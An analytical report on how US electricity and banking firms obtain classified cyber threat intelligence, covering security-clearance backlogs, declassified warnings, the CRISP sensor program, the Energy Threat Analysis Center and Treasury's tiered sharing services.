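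The shortage of cleared employees is easier to believe, because a utility knows how many it has whether or not the attack is real. It is less clear how many would be enough, and CyberScoop's account contains no figure. Twenty-two percent of participants also said the exercise had not effectively tested utilities' plans for communicating with groups such as law enforcement and state officials.

### What later editions add

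GridEx VIII, in November 2025, simulated a coordinated attack by a nation state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) lists a sporting event, drones and military threats among the elements of the scenario. More than 370 organizations took part, 48 percent more than in 2023, which implies a 2023 total of about 250. Participation was higher in 2017, at 450 organizations, though NERC may have changed how it counts them.

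NERC released its lessons from the 2025 exercise on March 2, 2026, the American Public Power Association reported. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* summarizes three of the recommendations, and none of them concerns clearances:

- Defense installations should work with industry on a shared picture of how much they depend on the grid.
- The regional coordinators who oversee the grid should improve their communication with the industry's coordinating council in a large emergency.
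- The US and Canadian governments should help industry identify technology it may legally use against drones.

The absence of clearances from this list is mildly reassuring, because a scenario with a hostile state and military threats gives utilities plenty of reason to want classified intelligence. But three recommendations are weak evidence that the shortage has ended. NERC may have dealt with clearances elsewhere, or other problems may have become more urgent. The first recommendation also implies that utilities and the military still lack a common understanding of partly sensitive matters.

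The 2017 finding is evidence only about 2017, so anyone citing it as NERC's view of the grid after the 2023 or 2025 exercise would need a matching passage from the later reports.

### More than a year for an Energy Department clearance

On April 4, 2017, seven months before GridEx IV, Dave McCurdy, chief executive of the American Gas Association, told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that he had applied to the Energy Department for a Top Secret clearance more than a year earlier and was still waiting. The delay was surprising because he had chaired the House Intelligence Committee as a congressman and already held a Defense Department clearance, according to Morning Consult's *As DOE Prepares for Cyberattacks, Energy Industry Wants More Clearances*.

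His Defense clearance should have helped because of reciprocity between agencies. Lindy Kyzer explained on the jobs site ClearanceJobs that the Energy Department's highest authorization, "Q", requires the same background investigation as a Top Secret clearance. Someone with a Top Secret clearance from the Defense Department should therefore be able to get a Q clearance without a new investigation.

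Neither account of the hearing gives the level of McCurdy's Defense clearance. If it was Top Secret, the Energy Department apparently failed to apply the reciprocity rules. If it was only Secret, he needed a deeper investigation and had joined the same queue as everyone else, so his long wait would not be evidence of a reciprocity failure.

McCurdy put most of the blame outside the Energy Department, saying that its officials were trying to move the applications along and that the process was "kind of fouled up" across the government. Kyzer's explanation supports him. The department ran its own clearance program, but the Office of Personnel Management conducted most of its investigations, so the government-wide backlog delayed Energy's applicants too.

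McCurdy also said that Secret clearances were easier to get but less valuable to the industry, and that the backlog that mattered was for Top Secret and above. DHS normally sponsors people only for Secret, so if he was right, the department could clear hundreds more executives without giving them the reports they most wanted.

Another witness, Duane Highley, who ran an electric cooperative in Arkansas, asked for a more streamlined clearance process. Colonel Gent Welsh of the Washington National Guard suggested using each governor's homeland security adviser, who can sponsor people for clearances, and said that Washington state had done this successfully. A willing sponsor can start an application sooner but presumably can't shorten the investigation, so this route would have helped most where companies struggled to find a sponsor.

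The White House already knew about the problem. In December 2016, the Obama administration had told the Energy Department to "convene a discussion" about clearances for industry within 120 days. The instruction was modest, since a discussion would not itself give anyone a clearance. The deadline fell on the day after the hearing, and the department did not immediately tell Morning Consult whether it had met it.

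### The banks made a similar request

A financial sector representative also asked a House panel for more clearances, according to Defense Daily's *Financial Sector Wants More Security Clearances To Bolster Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The testimony probably dates from the 2010s, because it concerned the sector's work with the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, a DHS operations center that CISA later absorbed.

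The witness was less critical than McCurdy. The witness said that banks were already benefiting from information sharing, but that they would get classified information faster, and get more value from it, if more people in the industry had access and the government improved how it shared.

None of these people was a neutral observer. Trade associations speak for their members, and companies have little reason to refuse clearances when the government pays for the background investigations. McCurdy was also describing his own application. He headed an association and operated no pipelines, so his experience is weak evidence of how long a utility's security chief would have waited.

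The energy complaints are not fully independent of one another. Gas and electricity companies both deal with the Energy Department, and CyberScoop presented the GridEx finding as a continuation of requests that McCurdy and others had already made. The banks work mainly with the Treasury and DHS, so their testimony is better corroboration. It reduces the likelihood that the problem was confined to the Energy Department, but it can't establish how many more clearances would have been worthwhile.

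The age of these complaints weakens them as evidence more than bias does. The most recent dates from July 2019, when Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, suggested to a House subcommittee that Congress do more to ease clearances for critical personnel.

| Date | Complaint | Does it still hold in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Probably the 2010s | A financial sector witness wanted more people in industry to have access | Partly. The Treasury still nominates bank staff, but it now sends banks mostly unclassified products |
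| April 2017 | McCurdy had waited over a year for an Energy Department clearance | Doubtful as a typical wait. The Defense Department has taken over most investigations, and the government has set a much shorter target |
| November 2017 | GridEx IV found too few cleared utility staff | Unclear. DHS has cleared many people since, but its totals don't separate out utilities |
| July 2019 | Robb wanted easier clearances and faster declassification | Declassification probably remains a problem, since the Treasury recently made a similar complaint about other agencies |

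### The case for declassifying faster

In 2019, Robb mainly asked the government to declassify threat information sooner and share it with companies. "We don't need to know the origins," he told the subcommittee, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Energy grid experts see need for more information sharing with government*.

McCurdy had said nearly the same thing two years earlier while asking for more clearances. He told the senators that his members did not need to know sources and methods, but did need to know whether a threat was "actionable and directly relevant" to their own situation. The two men disagreed more about the quickest way to inform companies than about what companies should learn.

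Karen Evans, the first head of the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, planned to share threat intelligence with companies without requiring clearances. Soon after taking the job, she told a congressional panel that her office would distill intelligence into reports that companies could act on immediately, according to PubKGroup's *Energy's Cyber Office Looks to Keep Industry in The Loop*. The reports would explain how to respond to a threat but omit its potentially classified details. PubKGroup contrasts this with the Homeland Security approach, which companies had criticized because their employees could need clearances to see the data.

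The plan is based on the sensible view that an engineer can block a malicious address or disable a vulnerable feature without knowing about the informant or wiretap an agency may have to protect. If officials can separate the instruction from the evidence, they can give the engineer the instruction and she can act on it the same day. She couldn't do that if only a cleared executive had heard it.

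Declassified reports also reach far more companies. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, while DHS had 1,991 active private-sector clearances across all sectors in 2024. Even if each clearance belonged to a different utility, about a third of utilities would have none. When a congressman asked about small utilities in 2019, Evans said her office was working to promptly get them the same information as large companies, partly through state officials.

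In March 2019 the E-ISAC issued a bulletin on Chinese equipment suppliers, and by July NERC was preparing a follow-up alert that covered Huawei and ZTE. Robb said the two documents would give the industry strategic warning about compromised supply chains, and that the E-ISAC could then offer better analysis and suggest mitigations. NERC planned to issue the alert at Level 2 of three, which meant it would recommend specific actions and require companies to respond. NERC could therefore press utilities to consider the risk without first clearing anyone to read the intelligence behind it.

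This remedy also has drawbacks, because somebody has to rewrite each report and a precise instruction can reveal what the government knows. If an agency tells every utility to block one obscure address, the hackers who use it may realize that someone has been watching them. Agencies will therefore be tempted to delay the warning or make it vaguer. Faster declassification also would not settle companies' responsibilities and liabilities. Evans asked Congress to clarify these, and told the subcommittee that the legal framework for sharing needed to be "more robust".

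Robb and Evans both saw declassification as the way to reach most people and clearances as useful for a few. Robb asked at the same hearing for clearances to be easier to get, and Evans said her office regularly gave companies both classified and declassified briefings.

### Would executives pay to act on an unexplained warning?

An executive may refuse to spend heavily in response to a warning if she can't see the evidence for it. This is a plausible objection to Evans's plan, but it has less authority than the complaints about backlogs because, judging by press accounts of these hearings, no witness appears to have made it.

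The objection matters little for easy measures. A utility can block an address in minutes and loses almost nothing if the warning is wrong. But replacing a manufacturer's equipment across hundreds of substations could take years and cost millions of dollars. Before approving that, an executive would want to know whether the intruders have actually entered a utility like hers or whether an analyst merely thinks they could, and she can't learn this from an instruction without reasons. McCurdy's demand for information relevant to each company's "particular environment" supports the objection to some extent, because a company can't easily judge relevance from an instruction alone.

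A classified briefing could supply the missing evidence, but the executive often has to persuade other people too. State commissions decide whether many utilities may recover such costs from their customers. In June 2019, Evans's office worked with the commissioners' national association to help commissioners evaluate utilities' cybersecurity practices, partly to inform decisions about investment. A cleared executive whose briefing convinces her that she must replace the equipment can't explain why to commissioners who lack clearances, or to most of her board.

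For an expensive measure, then, she needs a declassified version that gives some of the reasons as well as the instruction. It might state that intruders have entered several utilities through a particular device, and how confident the agency is, but not how the agency found out. Cleared executives have heard the full account and know which omitted details a commission would ask about, so they could help officials write it.

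## Electricity: clearances combined with network sensors

The electricity industry has a third way to benefit from secret intelligence, besides security clearances and declassified warnings. Utilities send data about their network traffic to the government, where analysts compare it with what the intelligence agencies know. If the analysts find a threat, the utility gets an alert that an engineer without a clearance can act on.

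The industry still wants clearances for its chief executives and some of its analysts. It has pursued them largely through a council that meets with senior federal officials.

### The chief executives' council

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) is the electricity industry's sector council, and most of its members are chief executives. In October 2010 a presidential advisory panel recommended that the White House start talking to the heads of electric and nuclear companies about major threats. According to a history by the ESCC (2016), a group of chief executives met the secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security in July 2012, and the industry received a classified briefing that September, before it had a formal committee. The committee first met in January 2013 and later became the ESCC. The history doesn't cover who was cleared for the briefing or how.

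The council had 27 members in April 2026, according to the *ESCC Brochure*. Three utility chiefs and the heads of the three main trade associations, all council members, form its Executive Committee. One of these six, Duane Highley, asked the Senate in 2017 for a more streamlined clearance process. The other council members range from the head of Duke Energy to the head of a municipal utility in Wakefield, Massachusetts.

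An agenda from the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2025) illustrates how clearances affect access to these meetings. On June 27, 2025, members met officials at the Energy Department for a 90-minute briefing at the Secret level, then an hour at the Top Secret/SCI level, and then an afternoon of unclassified discussion. A member with only a Secret clearance would have had to leave after the first briefing.

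The briefings were on the agenda even though DHS had, three months earlier, abolished CIPAC, which gave the councils a legal basis for meeting privately. The industry was worried about its other discussions, and in a paper held by the online archive ToxicDocs, it asked the Energy Department to work with DHS so that companies could "speak candidly about security challenges without fear of public disclosure".

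### A request for SCI access

The Energy Department has its own clearance office for the industry, the State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Clearance Program – Energy Sector, within its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). The 2010 executive order on clearances covers the same four groups, so the office is probably the energy branch of the order's government-wide program.

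An email exchange shows how the industry uses the office. Scott Aaronson handles security at the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities. In *Request for Clearance Upgrade* (2025), sent on July 18, he asked the office to start SCI access for Drew Maloney, the institute's new chief executive, because Maloney's job had put him on the ESCC's Executive Committee.

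He gave no other reason, mentioned no particular threat and didn't explain what Maloney would do with the intelligence, so he apparently expected the council seat to be enough to open the discussion. The June agenda strengthens the argument that Maloney meets the 2010 order's test for access above Secret, because a council that holds SCI-level briefings can claim that its leaders need SCI access to attend.

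The office replied within an hour and a half that it would "circle back on path forward". The exchange ends there, so it shows how the industry asks for access but not whether Maloney got it. Maloney already held a Top Secret clearance through the State Department, which should have spared him some of the investigation. Even so, Aaronson, the security chief of a large Washington trade association, wrote that he wasn't sure of the right procedure. A small utility would probably find the process harder.

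Maloney also runs an association rather than a power company. He can tell officials what the industry needs and persuade his members to take a threat seriously, but he can't disconnect a compromised device. Whether that role justifies access to the government's most tightly held intelligence depends on how much of the council's work is persuasion.

The email became public incidentally, through a lawsuit in which the Sierra Club (2025), an environmental group, sought the Energy Department's communications between 30 new political appointees and more than 80 outside organizations. Aaronson had copied Alexander Fitzsimmons, later CESER's director, which is probably why the email was among the records. A request that a small cooperative sent only to the clearance office would probably not have been released, so these records can't show whether the office treats council members better than other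 applicants.

### How the sensors work

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) began at the Energy Department, which transferred its management to the industry in 2014, according to the Department of Energy. The E-ISAC, the electricity sector's sharing center, now runs it. The program works in six steps:

1. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's research laboratories, installs monitoring equipment at the utility, as NERC's *E-ISAC Expands Key Cybersecurity Program* describes.
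2. The equipment collects data about traffic on the utility's business network and sends it, encrypted, for analysis.
3. Analysts at the laboratory and the E-ISAC search the data with unclassified tools, looking for known hackers and for activity that recurs at several utilities.
4. The government also analyzes the data with classified tools. It can do this because the Energy Department belongs to the intelligence community, as the department notes in *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness*.
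5. The utility receives an alert about anything suspicious and, when necessary, a briefing on the threat to its own site. Its staff can also question the program's analysts directly.
6. The E-ISAC posts indicators from the program on its members' portal, so that utilities without sensors can use them too.

Suppose a computer at a utility connects to a server controlled by a foreign intelligence service, and the server's address is not on any public list of malicious addresses. The utility's security software has no basis for flagging the connection, but a government analyst recognizes the address from a classified report. The program can then tell the utility to examine that computer without explaining how anyone knew the server was hostile.

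An alert to one utility is also less likely to tip off the hackers than a declassified warning to the whole industry. But someone still has to decide that the alert reveals nothing sensitive, and the Energy Department and the E-ISAC don't publish how long that takes.

In CRISP, the government keeps the classified indicators and utilities send in their data, so utilities don't need equipment approved to hold secrets. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services did the reverse, sending classified indicators to companies until CISA closed it. Because the programs differ in this way, CISA's unfavorable verdict on its own program is weak evidence against CRISP.

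Utilities have to trust the people who receive their data. The E-ISAC's parent, NERC, enforces security standards with penalties that can exceed $1 million per violation per day, so a utility could reasonably fear that its sensor would supply evidence for a fine. In its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), the E-ISAC promises that it does not conduct compliance reviews and that participants keep ownership of their data. Most large utilities have joined, so they seem to have found such assurances adequate.

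The sensors are also limited because they monitor business networks, while the systems that operate substations and power plants often run on separate networks, known as operational technology. In December 2020 the Department of Energy (2020) announced a pilot to combine CRISP with Essence, a sensor platform that uses the physics of the grid to detect threats to control systems. But in 2026 the E-ISAC still described CRISP as a service that monitors participants' information technology networks. CRISP may therefore miss hackers who have already reached the control systems, unless their traffic also crosses the business network.

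### Who takes part and who pays

CRISP covered most Americans early on because the largest utilities joined first. Peter Behr reported the 2016 figures in *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* (2016). The latest figures are from *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), which the E-ISAC's chief executive gave to a House subcommittee.

| Date | Participants | Coverage | Source |
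|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Several dozen large utilities | Three-quarters of the US population | Behr |
| Undated, after 2014 | More than 26 utilities | 75 percent of electricity customers | Department of Energy |
| December 2025 | Number not given | More than 90 percent of US customers | Ball |

The share of customers makes the program look broader than it is. Twenty-six utilities would be less than 1 percent of the companies in the industry, even though they served three-quarters of its customers. The more recent figure counts customers "served by a company that has deployed CRISP sensors", as Sharla Artz of the utility Xcel Energy explained when testifying for the Edison Electric Institute at the same hearing. It could therefore include all the customers of a company with sensors on only part of its network.

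Participants pay a fee, but the E-ISAC doesn't state the amount in its guide. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017) said that the industry and the Energy Department both fund the program, but didn't say how much each contributes. In 2016, according to Behr, more than a thousand smaller utilities lacked the money or technical skills to deploy it fully.

In July 2018 Energy Secretary Rick Perry said he hoped to double the number of participating utilities that year, according to Nextgov's *DOE looks to double number of electric utilities sharing cyber threat data* (2018). The department also began CRISP +30, a program that helps smaller utilities, mostly cooperatives and those owned by local governments, take part. The name probably refers to Perry's goal, since adding 30 utilities to the 26 or so already enrolled would have roughly doubled participation. Neither witness in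 2025 said whether the department had met that goal.

Ball put past funding for CRISP +30 at about $3 million a year, which would be about $100,000 per utility if 30 utilities shared it equally. That is only a rough guide to the cost of including a small utility, since some may pay part of the cost themselves and the actual number of utilities could be different.

### A seven-month lead on Volt Typhoon

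The program's best-documented success concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that enters American infrastructure and stays there, apparently so it can cause disruption later. Microsoft and CISA exposed the group in May 2023. According to Ball, CRISP had been reporting on it to the Energy Department and participating utilities since October 2022.

A seven-month head start is valuable against Volt Typhoon, which relies on stealth. The group uses tools already on a victim's computers, so ordinary antivirus software has little to detect. Network traffic can still reveal the connections the hackers use to get in and out, and analysts who see traffic from many utilities at once are more likely to notice a pattern.

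Ball didn't say whether classified intelligence produced the detection. Analysts could have found the group by comparing traffic across utilities with unclassified tools. If so, the example would support pooling data but would be weaker evidence for combining that data with classified intelligence. He also didn't say how many utilities removed intruders as a result, or when utilities outside the program learned of the threat. And he was asking Congress to fund a program his organization manages, so he had reason to choose a favorable example.

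He also testified that no cyberattack is known to have cut off electricity to customers in North America. This is weak evidence that CRISP works, because it was also true before CRISP existed and because a group waiting for a future conflict would not have caused a blackout yet, even if the sensors had missed it.

No independent evaluation of CRISP appears to be public. A useful evaluation would compare how quickly participating and non-participating utilities discovered the same intrusions, and count how many alerts depended on classified analysis. The Energy Department and the E-ISAC presumably have much of the data needed.

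### Government and company analysts working together

Sensors are good at finding known addresses and unusual traffic, but an intelligence analyst can't learn from them which equipment would cause the most trouble if it failed. The Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC) exists partly to supply that knowledge. CESER leads it with the Energy Department's intelligence office, and five national laboratories contribute staff and technical expertise, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Threat Analysis Center*.

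The department began piloting the center in 2023. By December 2025 it had 17 private-sector members, according to the Edison Electric Institute, and was located at a national laboratory in Colorado. Analysts from utilities and oil and gas companies review threat intelligence there with government analysts. They judge what the intelligence means for energy companies and write advice, which the information-sharing centers for electricity and gas distribute. Ball testified that the partners meet in both classified and unclassified settings, so at least some company analysts presumably hold clearances.

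A clearance is more useful at the center than in an occasional executive briefing. An engineer who hears classified information alongside the officials responsible for it can ask whether the equipment involved is common and which precaution would be practical. She can then help write the version her colleagues are allowed to read.

The center's published results are modest. After news broke in late 2024 that the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had broken into US telecommunications companies, the center issued four threat memos between March and August 2025. Artz cited their more than 1,000 views on the E-ISAC portal as a sign of strong interest, but that is about 250 views per memo on a portal open to more than 1,900 organizations. Some were probably repeat views, and the count doesn't show whether anyone changed their systems in response.

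The memos were also less timely than CRISP's warning about Volt Typhoon. The first appeared months after the public learned about Salt Typhoon, so the memos could help utilities respond but couldn't warn them early. The center may have shared more urgent information with its members in private. The Energy Department now invites companies to complete a survey on whether the center's products are timely and useful. If the department published the answers, they would be better evidence than page views.

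### The center's future in Congress

The center operates under a cybersecurity program that Congress authorized for 2022 through 2026. A House bill, the *Energy Threat Analysis Center Act of 2026*, would renew the program through 2031 and explicitly allow the department to run it through the center. The House passed the bill on June 29, 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026), which covers a November 18 conference, mentions several energy cybersecurity bills still pending in Congress, presumably including this one.

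If the current authorization follows fiscal years, as such provisions usually do, it ended on September 30, 2026. The center could still continue, because Congress can fund a program whose authorization has expired, and the Energy Department still described the center as active in late November. But its future is less certain than that of the DHS clearance process, which has a permanent statute.

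The bill would authorize $50 million over five years, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. In *H.R. 7305, Energy Threat Analysis Center Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the department would spend $1 million of it in 2027 and $15 million in 2029, the peak year.

Some of the bill's other provisions could matter more to companies than the money:

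- The program would be exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as CIPAC was.
- The government would have to withhold information shared under the program from anyone who requested it under federal or state disclosure laws.
- The Energy Secretary would have "sole and unreviewable discretion" over which companies receive help or information.

The first two would make companies more willing to discuss their weaknesses. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find out whether the program works, and the bill as reported by the House committee doesn't require an evaluation to compensate. The third lets officials choose partners quickly, but leaves a rejected utility with no means of appeal. Large companies with seats on the council are well placed to be chosen because officials already know them.

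### What small utilities get

A large investor-owned utility can have a chief executive on the council, an analyst at the threat center and CRISP sensors on its network. Small utilities may have none of these. They depend mostly on the E-ISAC portal, and many don't use even that. The E-ISAC has just over 1,900 member and partner organizations, including Canadian ones and some that aren't utilities, so more than a thousand of the roughly 3,000 US utilities must be outside it.

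A company with access to the portal may not have anyone with time to read it. According to ExecutiveGov, Fitzsimmons said in March 2026 that some energy companies "might have one person working on" their operational or information technology, with no dedicated cybersecurity employee. That person can follow a specific instruction to examine one computer but can do little with a long list of indicators. The small utilities least able to afford a sensor may therefore benefit most from the tailored alerts it produces.

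When the government feared Russian attacks in early 2022, it reached the wider industry with unclassified advice. On February 23, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm wrote to energy executives, asking them to follow CISA's public "Shields Up" guidance, join one of the three energy sharing centers and report unusual activity more readily (Department of Energy, 2022). The department had also held threat briefings, but companies did not need cleared employees to follow the letter's instructions. For advice of this kind, the shortage of cleared utility employees that GridEx found in 2017 would have mattered less.

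A good reason to start with the large companies is that they serve most of the population, so a fixed amount of government effort protects more people there. But customer numbers are a poor guide to which utilities a hostile state might want to attack. Ball pointed out that some small utilities in remote areas supply infrastructure critical to national defense, so an attack on one of them could do serious damage without affecting many households.

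Sensors at small utilities can also help protect other companies. A sensor at a rural cooperative might be the first to record an intrusion that later spreads to larger companies, and the E-ISAC can share the indicators with small and large utilities. The Energy Department would probably gain more from putting sensors in another 30 small utilities than from clearing another 30 executives. Clearances can still help, because a chief executive who has heard the classified evidence may be more willing to pay for the sensors.

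## Banking: clearances, briefings and tiers of access

In 2012 hackers began flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic so that customers couldn't reach them, and the attacks were still going on in September 2013. A group called the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility, but SecurityWeek reported that US intelligence had linked the group to Iran. The link mattered to the banks because a government can usually sustain an attack longer than activists can, and may later try something worse than blocking a website.

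Officials explained the attacks to bankers in classified briefings. The Treasury and other agencies now pass threat information to banks in several other ways, most of which don't require a clearance.

### Clearances for a day

In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances and invited them to its field offices for a classified video briefing on "who was behind the keyboards", according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2013). The clearances lasted one day, according to Dark Reading's *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* (2013). Because the executives watched at FBI offices, their banks didn't need secure rooms. Reuters reported that more than 40 field offices were used. McFeely (2013), the FBI official in charge of cyber investigations, told the Senate in *Cybersecurity* that executives of more than 40 banks took part, which is compatible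 with the Reuters figure.

The FBI showed that it can clear people quickly when it wants to. But the attacks had already been going on for months, so the fast clearances did not provide an early warning.

The briefing probably did little for the banks' immediate defenses, because a bank protects its website by filtering out hostile traffic, and the same filters work whoever sends it. To reduce the traffic itself, the FBI and DHS gave more than 130 countries the addresses of nearly 168,000 computers that they believed hackers had infected for such attacks. They shared these addresses between October 2012 and June 2013. McFeely testified that foreign authorities acted on the lists and made the attacks less effective, which helped the banks whether or not their employees held clearances.

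Thomas Curry, then Comptroller of the Currency, disclosed a wider set of briefings that September. His office, the OCC, is part of the Treasury and supervises national banks. Curry (2013) told a Washington audience that the OCC had helped coordinate "a series of classified briefings for banks, third-party service providers, and examiners". He didn't say whether the FBI's briefing was one of them, and the OCC refused to discuss their classification level with Bank Innovation.

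Including the service providers made sense because most community banks buy their information technology, and often their security, from outside firms. One well-informed provider can therefore protect many banks whose own staff are told nothing. Examiners, who inspect banks for the regulator, could afterwards ask better questions about a bank's defenses, though they couldn't explain to uncleared staff why they were asking. The OCC also held a teleconference that about 750 community banks and savings institutions joined.

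### Why 250 clearances were not enough

In June 2012, Mark Clancy described the financial sector's classified briefings to a House subcommittee in *Cyber Threats to Capital Markets and Corporate Accounts* (Clancy, 2012). He was head of information security at the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which settles nearly all US trades in stocks and bonds. More than 250 people in the sector held clearances by then, so Bank Innovation was wrong to report that bankers were getting classified briefings for the first time.

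The industry's sector council and its sharing center, FS-ISAC, had obtained the clearances with the help of DHS and the Treasury. FS-ISAC also had representatives cleared for SCI, the highest level of access. They began attending daily briefings at DHS's operations center in 2011, before the attacks that made bank briefings well known.

Clancy nevertheless testified that the clearances were "not sufficient". The people who held them couldn't share what they heard, and their firms had no approved systems for handling classified data. Clearances were also hard to keep. DTCC had hired military veterans with access to SCI, but that access lapsed when they moved to the private sector.

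He suggested letting firms without government contracts set up accredited classified facilities. He also proposed that telecom carriers use classified data to filter the traffic going to financial firms. The government later offered a service similar to the second proposal, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which CISA closed in 2023.

Clancy was more enthusiastic about a pilot program called the Government Information Sharing Framework. From May 2010 to December 2011, federal agencies shared data on suspected state espionage with 16 financial institutions they considered able to protect it. The data later included classified technical analysis. Firms received it in a form they could use to search their own networks, with enough context to judge how serious a match would be.

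Many of the firms, including DTCC, then spent significantly more on detecting and blocking intrusions. Clancy testified that they could not easily have justified the expense before, because they hadn't understood the risk. This is fairly good evidence that executives are more willing to pay for security when they know the reasons for a warning. Clancy wanted the government to restart the pilot, so he had a motive to praise it, but he was partly describing his own company's decisions.

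The pilot also showed that the firms' existing teams and tools couldn't absorb raw threat data fast enough. The government had selected these firms for their competence, so a typical bank would presumably have struggled more.

The Defense Department ended the pilot in December 2011, for reasons unclear to the participants. They had expected DHS to continue the sharing, but it stopped that same month. More than five financial organizations later saw activity from hackers whom the industry had first learned about through the pilot. Clancy didn't say whether any of these organizations suffered harm, or whether they spotted the hackers because of what they had learned from the pilot.

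### Treasury nominates, Homeland Security decides

The Treasury "identifies and nominates" people in the financial sector for clearances under the 2010 executive order, according to its *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024). DHS decides whether to grant them, so a bank with a good relationship with the Treasury can get its security chief nominated, but the Treasury can't promise her a clearance.

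The Treasury's infrastructure office makes the nominations. *Coordination on Critical Infrastructure Protection at the U.S. Treasury*, by Bate, one of the office's managers, describes the nominees as partners "with a need to know", whose clearances allow more detailed conversations about emerging threats. The office nominated 308 people in 2023 and 2024, or about three a week. It had about 30 staff in 2024, who also ran exercises, coordinated incident response and wrote threat notices, so it probably depends on banks and trade groups to suggest many of the names.

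### The tiers in operation

The Treasury calls its newer services for the financial sector Project Fortress. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* (2025), it is built on four initiatives and combines Treasury programs with those of CISA and Cyber Command, the military command for cyberspace operations. The four initiatives are presumably the programs listed in the U.S. Treasury's *2024 U.S. Government Programs and Services for Financial Sector Security and Resiliency* (2024): an automated feed of indicators, security scans by CISA, a partnership with Cyber Command, and the Treasury Cyber Collaboration Suite (T-Suite), a center in downtown Washington where intelligence officials work with the industry. The Treasury mentions cleared industry staff only in connection with the T-Suite.

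The table combines these four programs with the Treasury's older services.

| Service | Who qualifies | What is exchanged | Clearance needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notices | US financial institutions, including credit unions | Threat reports, indicators and defensive measures | No |
| Monthly threat exchange | Security practitioners at US financial institutions | Talks by invited experts, with questions | No |
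| Automated feed (a pilot in 2024) | Financial institutions | Indicators from governments, participating firms and a national laboratory | None mentioned |
| CISA scans | Any critical infrastructure organization | Weaknesses found in the firm's internet-facing systems | No |
| Targeted warnings | The firm under threat | Urgent information about that threat | Only for classified details |
| Executive briefings | Visiting senior executives | The strategic outlook on threats | Only for classified briefings |
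| Cyber Command partnership | US global systemically important banks that complete a nondisclosure agreement | Technical information on foreign threats, in both directions | No |
| Joint work in the T-Suite | Cleared industry representatives | Intelligence and the industry's knowledge of its own systems | Yes |

Most institutions see only the general notices, some of which begin as classified reports, and the monthly exchange, which draws hundreds of viewers.

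Targeted warnings are useful when a general notice would be too slow or too revealing. Suppose analysts learn that a foreign intelligence service has stolen an administrator's password at one bank. A notice to the whole sector would embarrass the bank and might alert the hackers. Treasury can use the T-Suite to contact the bank privately, and the bank can change the password without involving a cleared employee. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cyber Collaboration Suite (T-Suite)* page doesn't list a clearance as a condition for receiving these warnings. But if the bank wants to know how the analysts found out, or what else the hackers were looking for, the answer may be classified, in which case it helps to have a cleared employee.

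The T-Suite also gives executives strategic briefings, holds weekly intelligence meetings and answers individual firms' questions. In other sessions, firms explain what they need to know about threats to particular financial functions. Officials in sharing programs often send what they happen to have instead of what companies could use, and these sessions can correct that.

The suite's location favors large banks, which often have staff in Washington. The chief executive of a bank in Montana would have to fly in for an executive briefing, whereas in 2013 bankers could go to an FBI office closer to home. In October 2024 the U.S. Treasury was still planning to have cleared industry staff work in the suite alongside officials. It now describes them as part of the center, but doesn't say how many there are or who employs them.

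The T-Suite may also explain an apparent contradiction. The infrastructure office told auditors that it had shared no classified information with firms in 2023 and 2024, yet in October 2024 the Treasury described a classified briefing program for the sector. The department's intelligence office runs the T-Suite, so the infrastructure office could truthfully say that it had shared nothing itself, even though the intelligence office was briefing bankers.

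The Cyber Command partnership, called UNDERADVISEMENT, is the most selective of these services. Within the financial sector, it is open only to the eight US "global systemically important banks", which international regulators consider so large and connected that their failure could damage the world's financial system. The partnership is voluntary and unclassified, and participants know who the others are.

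The eight banks in the smallest circle need only a nondisclosure agreement, while someone from a much smaller firm can be nominated for a clearance and so may see more secret information. Membership is probably restricted because Cyber Command wants information back, and a bank with operations around the world sees foreign hacking that a local lender would not. An agreement is much quicker to complete than a background investigation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to see secret evidence.

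### The large banks' own center

The largest banks also founded the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center to study systemic risk, the danger that one failure spreads through the financial system. Fortune's *U.S. Banking Group Forms Unit Aimed at Reducing Cyber Risk* (2016) reports that FS-ISAC announced the center in October 2016, after the six biggest US banks met that year with the main custody banks, which hold securities for other investors. CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center* names eight founders: JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, and the custody banks State Street and BNY Mellon. The same eight banks qualify for the Cyber Command partnership.

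The center was meant to address problems such as a cyberattack that stops DTCC from settling trades. If that happened, buyers and sellers wouldn't know which securities they owned or how much money they had, and even a bank with perfect defenses would suffer. The center's members work with government partners to find weak points in such systems and work out how to make them more resilient. The original partners were the Treasury, DHS and the FBI, according to FS-ISAC.

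In October 2020 the center became independent and took the name Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), with members at first from finance and energy (FS-ISAC, *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency*, 2020). Combining the two industries makes sense because data centers, trading floors and cash machines all need electricity. ARC also gives large banks and energy companies a place to plan together, which neither industry's own sector council provides.

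It is unclear whether the ARC uses cleared staff. The U.S. Treasury, which co-chairs the ARC's Public Sector Risk Committee, describes the ARC as a "controlled environment" where members and officials can collaborate securely. Such an environment would suit classified work and confidential business information equally well. Much of the analysis doesn't require classified intelligence, since the banks can work out for themselves which systems they all depend on. Classified intelligence would be more useful for judging which of those systems a hostile state is studying.

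### How digital asset firms got in

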